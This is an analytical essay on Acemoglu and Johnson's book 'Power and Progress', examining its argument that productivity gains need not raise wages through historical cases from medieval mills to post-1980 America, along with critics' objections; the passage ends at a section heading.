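# Power and Progress by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson: its argument and structure

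## What the book claims and how it argues

*Power and Progress: Our Thousand-Year Struggle over Technology and Prosperity* (2023) is a history of technology by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its examples run from medieval ploughs to artificial intelligence. Acemoglu works on economic growth, institutions and labour markets, and Johnson is a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. In 2024 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for research on institutions, the rules that govern an economy and its politics. Private property rights are an example of an economic institution, and constraints on politicians are an example of a political one (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024).

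Acemoglu and Johnson, whose earlier work was on institutions, argue in *Power and Progress* that new technology does not by itself raise most people's living standards. Whether it does is "an economic, social, and political choice", and the result depends on which technologies people develop and who has the power to decide. In the prologue, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) grant that nearly everyone in an industrial country now lives far better than people did three centuries ago, and that science and technology had a large part in this. But they argue that the gains did not spread automatically, and that they spread because citizens and workers in the early industrial societies organised, challenged the choices of a small elite and forced the gains to be shared more widely.

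In his 2023 review of the book, the economic historian Bruno Caprettini says that techno-optimists and machine-breakers both assume a society can speed up or slow down technology but cannot steer it. Acemoglu and Johnson think a society can also change what they call the direction of technology, which means the kinds of technology that people develop and use, as distinct from how fast they develop them. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) later expressed the idea in economic theory, using a frontier that shows all the ways a society could distribute its resources. A society can change who gets what by redistributing under its existing technology or by choosing a different technology.

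### Why higher productivity need not raise wages

The belief that the authors most want to dislodge is one they call the productivity bandwagon: that higher productivity automatically brings higher wages. Johnson said in an interview for EconoFact's *The Social Bias of Technological Change* (2023) that the two of them invented the term. (Johnson's own business school has since muddied it. MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?* defines the phrase as the happy outcome itself, something for society to aim at. In the book it names a doubtful belief.)

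In *Power and Progress*, a lecture for the United Nations University's development economics institute (WIDER), Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) trace this belief to Adam Smith, who expected the real price of labour to rise considerably as machinery improved. David Ricardo, writing a generation or so later, at first agreed that machines would help workers. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, he then changed his mind, probably because of what automation did in the textile industry.

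The belief assumes that higher productivity makes firms want more workers and that competition for workers then raises wages, but either assumption can be wrong.

The hiring step depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity, which everyday talk blurs. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the extra output that one more worker would add, and it is what matters to an employer deciding whether to hire. Chapter 1 illustrates the difference with an old joke about the factory of the future, which has two employees, a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. Output per worker is enormous, but a second man would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one, however productive the plant becomes.

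Car manufacturing is a less extreme example. If a carmaker brings out a better model, customers want more of them, the plant needs more workers, and each extra worker adds more value than before, so average and marginal productivity rise together. If the carmaker installs robots instead, cars per worker also rise, but an additional worker may add very little because robots already do the welding and painting that this worker would have done. The book calls this automation, meaning the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to do. The firm may still hire more workers if the robots cut its costs so far that sales surge. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this but argue that nothing guarantees it.

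Even when marginal productivity rises and employers would profit from more workers, pay rises only if employers have to compete for those workers. Coercion removes that need. Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress*, a summary of a lecture Acemoglu gave in June 2023, gives the examples of medieval windmills and the American cotton gin, which raised productivity in economies where peasants or enslaved people could not take their labour elsewhere. Free workers with only one employer within reach also have no rival offer to use as a threat. Bargaining matters too, wherever a firm makes profits above the normal level. Workers may obtain part of those profits through negotiation or custom, which economists call rent sharing. Where unions are weak and the custom has lapsed, the owners can keep the profits.

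New technology can itself shift bargaining power toward employers. The prologue begins its history with the panopticon, a circular prison that Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1791, in which a few unseen guards could make every inmate feel watched. His brother Samuel had first thought of the design while working in Russia, as a factory where a few overseers could control many workers. Acemoglu and Johnson observe that this kind of oversight lets an employer get harder work without paying more for it. In the WIDER lecture, they say that extra monitoring shifts income from workers to employers without raising productivity.

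### The wage bill

Part of the bandwagon's appeal to economists is mathematical. A standard formula for the output of an economy, the Cobb-Douglas production function, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. From this it follows that the marginal productivity of labour is (1−α) × Y/L, a constant fraction of average productivity. If employers pay workers their marginal productivity, then whatever raises output per worker by 10% raises wages by 10%. Anyone who starts from this formula has assumed the bandwagon before looking at any technology.

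In the WIDER lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson start from tasks instead. They place all the tasks in an economy along a line from N−1 to N. Machines can do the tasks up to some point I, and only people can do the rest. Automation moves I to the right. New tasks, meaning work that a technology creates for people, move N to the right. Because the line keeps its length, each new task at the human end removes an old one at the machine end. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share (the part of total income that goes to workers) is N − I, the length of the line where only people can do the tasks. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers receive 60% of income. If automation moves I to 0.45, they receive 55%.

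What workers receive altogether is then

wage bill = output × labour share

and automation pulls the two terms in opposite directions. Output rises, because a machine now does some task more cheaply than a worker did. The labour share falls, because workers have lost the task. How much output rises depends on how much cheaper the machine is. If it is only slightly cheaper, workers lose the whole task and the economy gains next to nothing in exchange.

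The figures below are invented, to show the sizes involved.

| | Output | Labour share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| So-so automation | 105 | 55% | 57.75 |
| Highly productive automation | 115 | 55% | 63.25 |
| New tasks | 105 | 62% | 65.1 |

Acemoglu and Johnson use "so-so automation" to mean automation that displaces workers but raises productivity little. Their stock example is the self-checkout till, which, according to their slides on *Power and Progress* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023), shifts the cashier's work to the customer without improving productivity. In the table, so-so automation makes the economy 5% richer and its workers nearly 4% poorer. Output would have to reach about 109 for workers to recover what they lose through their smaller share. Highly productive automation raises output above that level, and workers gain 3.25 while the owners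 of capital gain 11.75. New tasks benefit workers most, although they add no more to output than so-so automation does.

Acemoglu and Johnson's argument allows for automation to raise wages. In their 2024 paper, they write that this can happen when automation comes with new tasks or when other parts of the economy hire enough people.

The table also helps answer a complaint from the economics blogger Noah Smith, whose *Book review* (2024) is the most thorough hostile review of the book. Smith finds its account of productivity jumbled because Acemoglu and Johnson warn readers against trusting in productivity growth, then blame automation for delivering too little of it. The two positions are consistent, since so-so automation gives workers a smaller share of output that has barely grown. Smith has a better objection. He thinks Acemoglu and Johnson too often infer from stagnant wages that automation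 must have been the cause. The wage bill equals output times the labour share by definition, and this would be true even if the whole theory of tasks were wrong. The theory makes an empirical claim only when it holds that automation lowers the labour share and new tasks raise it. Testing that claim requires evidence, other than the wages that followed, of which tasks a technology removed and which it created.

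### Canals with and without locks

Caprettini raises the worry that the theory would be hard to refute and of little use if societies could choose any technology they liked, but credits Acemoglu and Johnson with an answer. They argue that institutions limit the options a society considers, and that influential people guide the choice among these by their vision. The book uses "vision" to mean a shared idea of which problems technology should solve, how it should solve them and who may be left worse off.

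Chapter 2 is about the vision of Ferdinand de Lesseps, a French diplomat who became a national hero for promoting the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869. The canal has no locks, the gated chambers that lift and lower ships between different water levels, because it did not need any. As The Roots of Progress describes it, the builders dug a big trench straight through the desert. In 1879 Lesseps took charge of a plan for a canal across Panama and insisted on building it the same way, at sea level.

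Panama had hills, heavy rain, unstable soil and a river, the Chagres, that flooded. The soil was one of the difficulties that Lesseps discovered too late, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Digging Across Panama*. About 22,000 people died there between 1881 and 1889, most of them from disease. The effort cost more than a billion francs and produced about 30% of the eventual canal, according to FreightWaves' *Panama Canal story shows success can follow epic failure*. The money ran out and the company collapsed. The United States later took over the site, controlled yellow fever and malaria by attacking the mosquitoes that spread them, built a canal with locks, and opened it in 1914.

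The design of the Panama canal is stronger evidence than the workers' deaths that Lesseps's vision was to blame for the disaster. In 1881 doctors did not know that mosquitoes carried malaria and yellow fever, so a humbler promoter would have lost many workers too. But Lesseps had an alternative to his design. At the 1879 Paris congress on the canal plan, the French engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay proposed a canal with locks and an artificial lake, much like the one the Americans built. Lesseps persuaded the congress to choose a sea-level canal, which required far more digging and so put more people in fever country for longer. Power and Progress is right about this part of the story, because success at Suez had given Lesseps a method and a public that trusted it, and the reasons for thinking Panama different received little attention.

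Smith thinks the Panama Canal example backfires. Acemoglu and Johnson call the project a "colossal failure", yet Panama today is much richer than its Central American neighbours, thanks to its canal, and Smith finds no mention of this in the book. This objection misreads chapter 2, where the failure is Lesseps's plan for a canal without locks, which nobody ever completed. The canal that made Panama prosperous used a different design and a different approach to disease. If anything, its success supports the book's argument, since it shows that there was a better way to reach the same goal. Smith argues more convincingly that the canal's troubles lay in its construction and had little to do with who shared the benefits. Lesseps's investors lost their money along with everyone else. The episode illustrates overconfidence well, but readers learn almost nothing from it about wages.

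### Persuasion as a kind of power

Lesseps had what chapter 3 calls persuasion power, the ability to get others to adopt one's ideas and to decide which options they discuss. He needed it because he could not order anyone to buy shares or vote for a sea-level canal. Acemoglu and Johnson treat persuasion power as a source of control over technology, alongside force and legal authority. Critics have criticized this more than any other part of their framework.

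Acemoglu and Johnson define power as "the ability of an individual or group to achieve explicit or implicit objectives", and write that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith objects that under this definition no outcome could ever count against power as the explanation, since whoever gets the loaf had the power by definition. Smith is also baffled that they put successful argument in an open society in the same category as slavery and feudalism.

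Smith is right that the definition is empty on its own, but the chapter goes on to name sources of persuasion power, most of which an outsider could check before knowing who won. The political scientist Henry Farrell, defending the book in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), quotes these passages at length. Political rules determine who takes part in decisions. Wealth buys support, including that of politicians and journalists. Contacts also matter. The book's example is Wall Street, whose social circle included many of the people who influenced the agenda, some of them former colleagues who had moved into government. Persuasion power also reinforces itself. People who are listened to gain status and money, which help them spread their ideas further, and a technology that enriches its makers gives them more influence over what comes next. The book's main present-day example is technology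 leaders.

At least parts of this can be tested. Farrell points to research by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, which the book also cites. They used freedom-of-information requests to study American judges who had attended economics seminars at pleasant resorts, at the expense of right-wing foundations. The judges' decisions changed measurably over the long term, and so did those of colleagues who had not attended.

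Smith returned to the argument in 2026 in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*. He concedes that it is reasonable to worry about rich people buying influence, and says Acemoglu and Johnson would have been on far more solid ground had they stopped there. In the same chapter, they also say that some ideas spread because they are simple and ring true, and that luck plays a considerable part. A blogger with no money or position who happens to write something convincing would then have power too, and the word would no longer explain anything. Smith adds that Americans did not need persuading to embrace the big technology companies, because they liked the products.

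Smith makes the stronger argument about the definition, but Farrell makes the better case for what can be saved from it. The defensible claim, which is narrower than the book's, is that people with money, office and connections are more likely than not to decide which ideas get considered, whatever the merits of those ideas. In a footnote, Smith sketches a version of persuasion power that evidence could refute, in which a person gains credibility by being right and others then accept that person's bad arguments on trust. Smith doubts that Acemoglu and Johnson are interested in such a model, but it almost exactly describes their chapter on Lesseps, whose success at Suez led others to trust his bad arguments about Panama.

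Caprettini points out that the theory still cannot explain why some bad ideas, such as conspiracy theories, catch on without powerful backers. It also does little to explain why so many ideas that start at the margins eventually win, which is awkward because Acemoglu and Johnson hope their own view will do the same.

Smith's more practical complaint is that it was often impossible to match a source to a claim, because the book closes with a bibliographic essay instead of footnotes or endnotes. For example, chapter 1 suggests that evidence is mounting for the fear that AI will impoverish billions of people in poorer countries, but Smith looked for the evidence and found no reference. The complaint is fair for the edition Smith used, but the German translation, *Macht und Fortschritt*, has nearly forty pages of numbered notes as well as the essay.

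### The eleven chapters

The first three chapters set out the framework. "Control over Technology" introduces the bandwagon and its two steps, "Canal Vision" discusses Lesseps, and "Power to Persuade" explains agenda setting. The history then runs chronologically. Chapter 4, "Cultivating Misery", covers farming, including the medieval improvements that did little for peasants. Chapters 5 and 6, "A Middling Sort of Revolution" and "Casualties of Progress", cover industrialisation in Britain, first the people who drove it and then the textile workers and others it harmed. Chapter 7, "The Contested Path", explains how growth came to be widely shared in the twentieth century, using the car industry as a leading example. Chapter 8, "Digital Damage", covers computers and the rise in inequality since about 1980. Chapter 9, "Artificial Struggle", is about artificial intelligence, and chapter 10,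 "Democracy Breaks", considers what AI and social media do to politics. Chapter 11, "Redirecting Technology", proposes remedies.

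## Medieval farming and the early factories

Acemoglu and Johnson write at length about the English Middle Ages and the first decades of British industry. By their account, people produced more in both periods, but most workers gained little.

### Mills, lords and cathedrals

Between 1000 and 1300, English farmers took up heavy wheeled ploughs, better crop rotation and horses, and landowners built mills. England had about 6,000 watermills at the end of the eleventh century, roughly one for every 350 people, and the number doubled over the next two hundred years. Even a small mill with five to ten workers did the work of thirty to sixty people grinding by hand. In chapter 4, Acemoglu and Johnson report that such improvements roughly doubled yields per hectare between 1000 and 1300. Farm productivity per person rose much less, by about 15% between 1100 and 1300, while the population grew from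 2.2 million to about 5 million.

Peasants worked longer and ate less over these centuries. The king's retinue, the nobles and the high clergy, together at most 5% of the population, took most of the surplus, which the book defines as output beyond what the population needs to survive and reproduce. Much of it paid for religious buildings. After 1100 the Church established cathedrals in 26 towns and built 8,000 new churches, and by 1300 the clergy owned a third of all farmland. Estimates for France put religious building at as much as 20% of total output between 1100 and 1250, a figure the book qualifies with "if true". Johnson told MIT News (2023) that every cathedral in Europe is "a symbol of despair and expropriation".

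A mill made an extra worker more valuable, so the first step of the bandwagon worked. The second step failed because lords did not have to compete for labour. Peasants owed their lord unpaid work, and courts he controlled settled disputes over how much. When his estate became more productive, a lord wanted more hours of work and could get them by demanding more from the peasants he already had. In some parts of England, peasants came to work twice as many hours a year in the lord's fields as they had before the Norman Conquest of 1066.

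Landowners also kept competitors out of milling. In 1191 Herbert the Dean put up a windmill, arguing that nobody should lose the free benefit of the wind. The abbot of Bury St Edmunds, whose mills could lose customers, demanded that he demolish it. Church courts decided all questions about the abbey's rights, so Herbert pulled the mill down just before the bailiffs arrived. At St Albans, tenants preferred to process their cloth and grind their grain at home because the abbey charged so much. One abbot tried to seize their cloth in 1274. After a violent confrontation in 1326, another confiscated their millstones and paved a courtyard with them.

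*The Medieval Agricultural Revolution*, a textbook chapter from CCCOnline, views the mills more favorably. It says that peasants resented the fees, but that mills made so much more food available that the fees were still worth paying. That may have been true in many places, but it cannot have been true at St Albans, because the abbot would not have needed to confiscate hand mills from people who thought his fee was fair.

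The Peasants' Revolt of 1381 showed the limits of force. The rebels broke into the Tower of London, and Richard II agreed to abolish serfdom but reneged once he had gathered a larger army. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that on ordinary days the Church's power to persuade did more than soldiers to keep peasants in their place. The clergy taught that society consisted of those who fought, those who prayed and those who worked, and anyone who publicly questioned Church teaching risked excommunication. It is hard to know how many peasants believed this, because they left few records. The tenants of St Albans, who resisted their abbots for a century and broke up the abbey courtyard during the revolt, do not seem to have been persuaded. Even peasants who didn't believe the clergy would have obeyed much the same, out of fear and because they had nowhere else to go.

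### Population and the Black Death

The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the TLS (2023), rejects the claim that most medieval peasants saw little or no improvement in their living standards. Real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of England's people in the mid-fourteenth century. Wages began to fall again more than a century later, and Seabright attributes this to population growth rather than to lords, who had not restored feudalism.

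The first half of this objection is mostly wrong, because the book's figures on farming describe the centuries before the plague, and chapter 4 covers the rise in wages after it at some length. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold pay at its customary level, but it failed because workers could leave for another manor or a town that paid more. The poet John Gower complained that work which used to cost two shillings now cost five or six. Acemoglu and Johnson find no similar evidence of rising wages in eastern and central Europe, where lords kept more control over peasants and there were fewer towns to escape to. This comparison is the best evidence in the chapter, because labour became scarce in both regions but wages seem to have risen only where workers could leave.

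The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Chapter 4 does not mention the later fall in wages. According to the chapter, English real incomes had risen for centuries by the time Thomas Malthus was writing, at the end of the eighteenth century.

Population growth also explains more of the earlier period than the book suggests. A 15% rise in output per rural person over 200 years is about 0.07% a year, or 2% in a generation, which is too slow for a peasant to notice. The population grew about six times as fast. The chapter's figures allow a rough check. The towns grew from 200,000 people to about a million, so the rural population doubled from 2 million to 4 million. If each rural person produced 15% more, farm output grew by a factor of 2.3, almost exactly the same as England's population, and output per head hardly changed. A fairer society would have fed its peasants better at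 any date, but there was almost no increase per head for them to share.

Malthus argued that population growth cancels any improvement in the lives of the poor. One of Acemoglu and Johnson's replies is that the aristocracy and the Church, not the fertile poor, consumed the medieval surplus. But their definition of the surplus excludes what people needed to survive, so it does not count the food that kept nearly 3 million additional people alive. Coercion explains how the cathedrals were built and why peasants worked longer and ate less when average output was holding steady, but it is not needed to explain why better ploughs and mills failed to make the average person richer.

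### Enclosure

Serfdom had ended by the eighteenth century, but about a third of English farmland was still common land, where villagers had customary rights to graze animals and collect firewood. Landowners wanted to enclose this land, or turn it into private property, and in 1773 Parliament made this easier. The agricultural writer Arthur Young had declared in 1767 that the universal benefit of enclosure was fully proved, but he changed his mind after travelling to see the results. By 1800 he was arguing that landowners could have consolidated their fields without taking poor villagers' cows. The Board of Agriculture, which employed him, no longer wanted to publish his views on enclosure.

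Enclosure supports the book's argument better than the mills do, because the losses were large and the gains may have been small. Estimates of its overall effect on yields range from none to a significant increase. On light soils and pasture, according to chapter 4, open-field farmers got yields within 10% of those on enclosed land. In their 2024 paper, Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that weavers who later lost their living to machines found it hard to go back to farming, partly because enclosure had left so little common land.

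### The new manufacturers

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in Chapter 5 that industry took off first in Britain because of a class of ambitious people from modest families. George Stephenson, who built the first modern railway line, had illiterate parents and learned to read only after he turned eighteen. Richard Arkwright, who grew rich from mechanical spinning, started out as a barber and wigmaker. Of 226 people who founded large industrial enterprises in this period, two came from the peerage and fewer than a tenth had any connection to the upper classes. Centuries of change, including a civil war, had loosened the old hierarchy enough that such people could rise if they made money.

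The early manufacturers wanted to join the upper classes rather than overthrow them, and Arkwright, for example, bought an estate. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, they also adopted the aristocracy's contempt for the poor, then called the "meaner sort", so their vision of progress did not include higher wages.

It is doubtful that the factory owners' "vision" explains much about the wages they paid. A manufacturer can pay no more than the going rate without holding any theory about the lower orders. Stephenson belonged to the same class as Arkwright, yet the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which he built, paid double the local wage of a pound a week when it opened in 1830. Drivers needed rare skills, and ticket sellers handled large amounts of cash, so the company had reason to pay for people it could trust. The kind of work seems to explain the difference in pay better than the owners'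 outlook does.

Textile mills needed obedient workers more than skilled ones. Before the factories, merchants supplied wool to people at home and paid them by the piece to spin or weave it. Weavers commonly took Monday off and made up the time on Friday and Saturday nights. A factory owner who had bought expensive machinery wanted it running day and night. Arkwright put his first mills near coal mines so that he could hire the miners' wives and children, whom employers thought more obedient than men. Other children came from workhouses as "apprentices", and the law forbade them to leave. The average working year rose from about 2,760 hours in the middle of the eighteenth century to 3,115 in 1800 and 3,366 by 1830, or nearly 65 hours a week.

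Workers had few means of objecting. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law prevented workers from combining to bargain over pay. Employers in the same area could agree not to hire anyone who had quit another mill, and the government did not intervene.

A hostile review published by the Cato Institute objects that field and workshop jobs also had long hours, that every organisation monitors its workers, and that people who moved to the cities had reasons for doing so. The figures on hours answer the first objection because they show an increase over earlier work. The last objection is more serious, and Acemoglu and Johnson admit that historians disagree about how much of the extra work people chose. But workhouse children had hardly any choice, and many adults plainly disliked the mills. By 1820 handloom weavers, who worked at home, earned over a quarter less than factory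 workers, yet hundreds of thousands of them kept weaving. Some valued their independence, while others had nowhere to go because the mills preferred women and children and were not expanding fast enough to take them.

### Spinners, weavers and Ricardo

Automation in the cotton industry both helped and hurt workers. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour. By about 1795, with power-assisted machines, it took 300. Spinners rioted against the machinery in 1779, but the protests died out because the cheap yarn had to be woven and weavers still worked by hand. In the 1780s and 1790s, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Acemoglu and Johnson have this case in mind when they grant that automating one task can raise the demand for workers in another.

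The power loom then arrived, and no similar boom elsewhere absorbed the weavers it displaced. By 1820 handloom weavers' real wages were about a quarter of their peak. In their 2024 paper, Acemoglu and Johnson treat this decline as the effect of automation that their theory predicts, but the figures they collect fit that explanation less neatly when compared with one another.

| | 1806 | 1820 | 1830–33 |
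|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms in Britain | very few | 14,150 | at least 100,000 |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 213,000 |
| Handloom weaver's weekly wage (shillings) | 20 | 8.25 | 6.25 |

About 85% of the fall in weavers' money wages between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, when factories employed some 11,000 weavers and 240,000 people wove by hand. Power looms were still few, and in the first decade of the century they were hardly faster than handlooms, so they cannot have caused most of the fall. The growing number of weavers probably contributed more. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and people kept entering the trade while pay was collapsing. The power loom's effect is clearest later. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and between 1831 and 1850 the number of handloom weavers dropped from 240,000 to 40,000.

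The Luddites were English textile workers who began smashing machinery in 1811. Smith is amused that the book defends them as "right to worry about knitting frames decimating their livelihoods". In the WIDER lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson say more cautiously that the Luddites were "not entirely wrong". The cautious version is better, because workers can be right that a machine will ruin their trade without being right that it will harm workers in general. The rioters of 1779, for example, attacked machines that soon made weavers prosperous.

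Spinning machines were already in use when David Ricardo formed his first opinion about machinery. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819, as a new member of Parliament, he told the Commons that employers with machines needed as many workers as before. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that his opinions had changed considerably. In between, he had sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, and in August 1819 troops had broken up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, in an area with many angry weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson think these events changed his mind, though they acknowledge nobody has found out exactly when it changed. They also note that the economic historian Joel Mokyr reads the new chapter differently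 and thinks Ricardo still expected machinery to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

### Slow wages or slow growth?

The weavers' experience may not have been typical. Historians have argued for decades about average real wages, partly because they disagree about how to measure prices. The estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson compare for the rise in real wages from 1770 to 1833 range from 8% to 40%. Even the highest is little more than 0.5% a year. In each of the rival series, wages barely moved before the 1810s and grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. The prologue's statement that textile factories did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years is therefore too strong for the economy as a whole, although real pay in the cotton mills hardly rose between 1820 and 1850.

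The book's own figures suggest that wages may have grown slowly mainly because productivity did. According to chapter 5, British output per person grew by half in the roughly 120 years to 1820, which is about a third of one per cent a year, or 18% over fifty years. The estimates of wage growth range from 0.1% to a little over 0.5% a year, on either side of that rate.

Such slow growth is more plausible given how small the cotton industry was. It produced about 1% of British national income in the early 1780s and 7–8% thirty years later, so even great improvements in its machinery did little to raise average output across the economy. Annual working hours also grew by about 13% between the middle of the eighteenth century and 1800. Anyone who worked that much longer for a smaller rise in yearly earnings was paid less per hour, which would support the book's argument. But the extra hours may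 well account for most of the growth in output per person, in which case output per hour rose little and employers had little gain to withhold. Pay still lagged behind output on the lower wage estimates, as Acemoglu and Johnson's theory predicts, but it kept up on the highest.

Smith argues that if textile machines impoverished British workers, their modern equivalents should have done the same elsewhere. But clothing was China's biggest export category in 1995, and as its factories filled with such machines, wages soared in the garment industry and across the economy. Bangladesh also specialises in garments, and incomes there have tripled since 1990.

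Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that the machines affected workers differently in the two settings. The power loom took over a trade that supported 240,000 weavers. A sewing machine needs an operator, and garment work gave young women arriving from farms new jobs without displacing anyone. Their framework also predicts higher pay wherever employers have to compete for workers, as Chinese factories eventually did.

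That answer defends the economic part of the argument but weakens the political part. In their 2024 paper, Acemoglu and Johnson write that workers share in growth only under the right combination of technological and political conditions. Chinese workers had no independent unions or competitive elections, yet their wages rose because demand for labour grew so fast. British workers before 1830 had neither political power nor an economy growing nearly that fast, so we cannot tell from their experience which of the two would have helped them more.

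## Why gains were shared after 1850 and less so after 1980

British workers eventually gained from industry, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to two conditions. New technology has to create tasks for people as well as take tasks away, and workers need enough bargaining power to claim part of what they produce. In chapters 6 and 7, they argue that both conditions developed after 1850 and were most fully met in the three decades after the Second World War. Acemoglu says in Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu* that income per person grew by more than about 2% a year in over a dozen countries during those decades, and that workers with little education shared fully in the growth. In chapter 8, he and Johnson argue that both conditions failed in the United States after about 1980.

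### Railways and American machinery

Railways created jobs for drivers, guards and clerks, and more jobs in the industries that supplied them or sent goods by rail. Railways also paid well, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute partly to train drivers being harder to supervise than spinners in a mill. Economists use the term "efficiency wage" for pay set above the going rate so that workers take care not to lose their jobs.

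Acemoglu and Johnson also cite American manufacturers, who had few skilled craftsmen and so designed machines and standardised parts that let less-skilled workers make good products. These methods later spread to Britain and the rest of Europe. Smith asks how they differed from British textile machines, which also let unskilled people do artisans' work, and finds no answer in the book. The book's example of Samuel Colt's gun factory makes the question harder, because the American method there saved labour but still needed skilled workers. A superintendent reported that interchangeable parts cut the labour required by about half, and that the remaining work needed "first-class labour" at the highest pay. A likelier difference is how many workers the machines could displace, since Britain had many handloom weavers whose work the power loom could take over, while American manufacturers had too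 few craftsmen to begin with.

British workers also gained bargaining power. Parliament formally recognised trade unions in 1871 and soon afterwards repealed the laws under which employers could prosecute workers for breaking their contracts. But these dates do not fit the argument well, because real wages began to grow steadily in the mid or late 1830s, more than thirty years earlier, when few working men could vote. Legal unions cannot have started that rise, though they may have helped workers keep up with a growing economy later.

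### Car making in the United States

American carmakers automated heavily, yet their workforce grew from a few thousand people in 1899 to more than 400,000 in the 1920s. Electricity made much of this possible. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts, so managers had to put the machines where the shafts ran. With an electric motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, as Ford did. The new plants needed engineers to plan production and office staff to manage it, and Acemoglu and Johnson say companies trained people for such tasks and paid them well.

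It is less clear that new tasks account for most of the 400,000 jobs. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 in the mid-1920s, and the surge in sales may explain much of the hiring, as the productivity bandwagon would imply. Smith makes a similar complaint about electricity in general, which created new industries but also took over work such as making candles and washing clothes. It is unclear how Acemoglu and Johnson know which effect was larger.

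Census records give better evidence that new tasks matter. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises research which found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But this finding covers the whole period since 1940, so it cannot show whether new tasks became rarer after 1980.

In 1914 Ford roughly doubled basic pay to five dollars a day, largely because so many workers were quitting. The book calls Henry Ford a pioneer of a more cooperative relationship with workers, but Smith objects that Ford hired thugs to shoot union organisers. Smith is right that this was hardly cooperation, and Ford held out against the union until 1941. Like English labourers after the Black Death, his workers got higher pay because they were free to leave.

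Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that inequality rose in the early twentieth century, partly because unions were still weak. In their account, the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, strengthened unions against employers. A 1935 law required employers to bargain with the unions their workers chose, and General Motors (GM) recognised the United Auto Workers (UAW) in 1937 after workers occupied its plants.

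### Bargaining over machines

After the war, manufacturers brought in numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions instead of being operated by hand. An employer could have office staff write the instructions, leaving the operator with little to do, or could teach the operator the new work. The UAW fought for operators to be taught, especially at GM. Acemoglu says in the Equitable Growth interview that the union sometimes succeeded, and that workers received training and new job titles along with the machines. When shipping containers arrived, the West Coast dockworkers' union similarly accepted the machinery in return for reorganised work, and Acemoglu says both employment and wages rose.

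Acemoglu admits that the better examples come from Germany and the Nordic countries. Some union members opposed both American deals, and later leaders did not always repeat them. American law also leads unions to bargain workplace by workplace, so a union that wins expensive terms puts its plant at a disadvantage. Nordic unions bargain for a whole industry, and because many of the firms depend on exports, the unions also care about investment and productivity. Acemoglu adds that a union that asks only for higher wages gives employers another reason to automate. The book's two conditions can therefore work against each other.

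### What changed around 1980

The first cause chapter 8 gives for the change is that American businesses organised against regulation and unions, which reduced workers' bargaining power. Managers also adopted the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that a company's only social responsibility is to make profits for its shareholders, and this weakened the custom of sharing profits with workers. In the interview, Acemoglu says few Americans now object when a chief executive takes a $10 million bonus while laying people off, and he thinks they would not have accepted this in 1950.

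Some evidence supports this part of the story. The WIDER lecture reports a 2022 study by Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire, who followed firms before and after a manager with a business degree took over. Five years later, average wages in the American firms were 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, and hourly wages in the Danish firms were 2.8% lower. The new managers did not make their firms more productive, so the lower pay seems to reflect less rent sharing rather than better machines. However, firms that already planned to hold down pay may have been more likely to appoint such managers.

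Another cause was a change in vision. Many early programmers wanted computers to give ordinary workers more autonomy, but by the 1980s the software industry was selling companies a way to reorganise with fewer low-skilled employees. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* (2023) quotes the book's complaint that this destroyed "well-paying jobs for noncollege workers". The reviewer jokingly replies that he wrote the review without a secretary or typist. Word processors are plainly useful, but his reply doesn't address what the typists earned afterwards.

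Acemoglu and Johnson also blame the American tax code, which came to favour equipment and software over labour. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax, a machine that does the same job costs 110, and the government taxes labour at 25% and equipment at 5%. The firm pays 125 for the worker and 115.50 for the machine, so it automates even though the machine costs more before tax.

German and Japanese manufacturers also automated rapidly, but they created new technical tasks and retrained workers for them. German works councils represent employees in talks with management about new machinery and training. Acemoglu and Johnson take the contrast as evidence that American companies had a choice. Smith objects that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s, while American wages stagnated. Japan is therefore a poor example of how to raise pay, though it may show how to keep jobs.

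Ageing may explain part of the contrast. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) attributes the faster spread of robots in several European countries largely to faster demographic change. A manufacturer short of young workers has good reason to buy robots and also to keep and retrain its existing staff, whatever its vision of technology.

### Political power at the top

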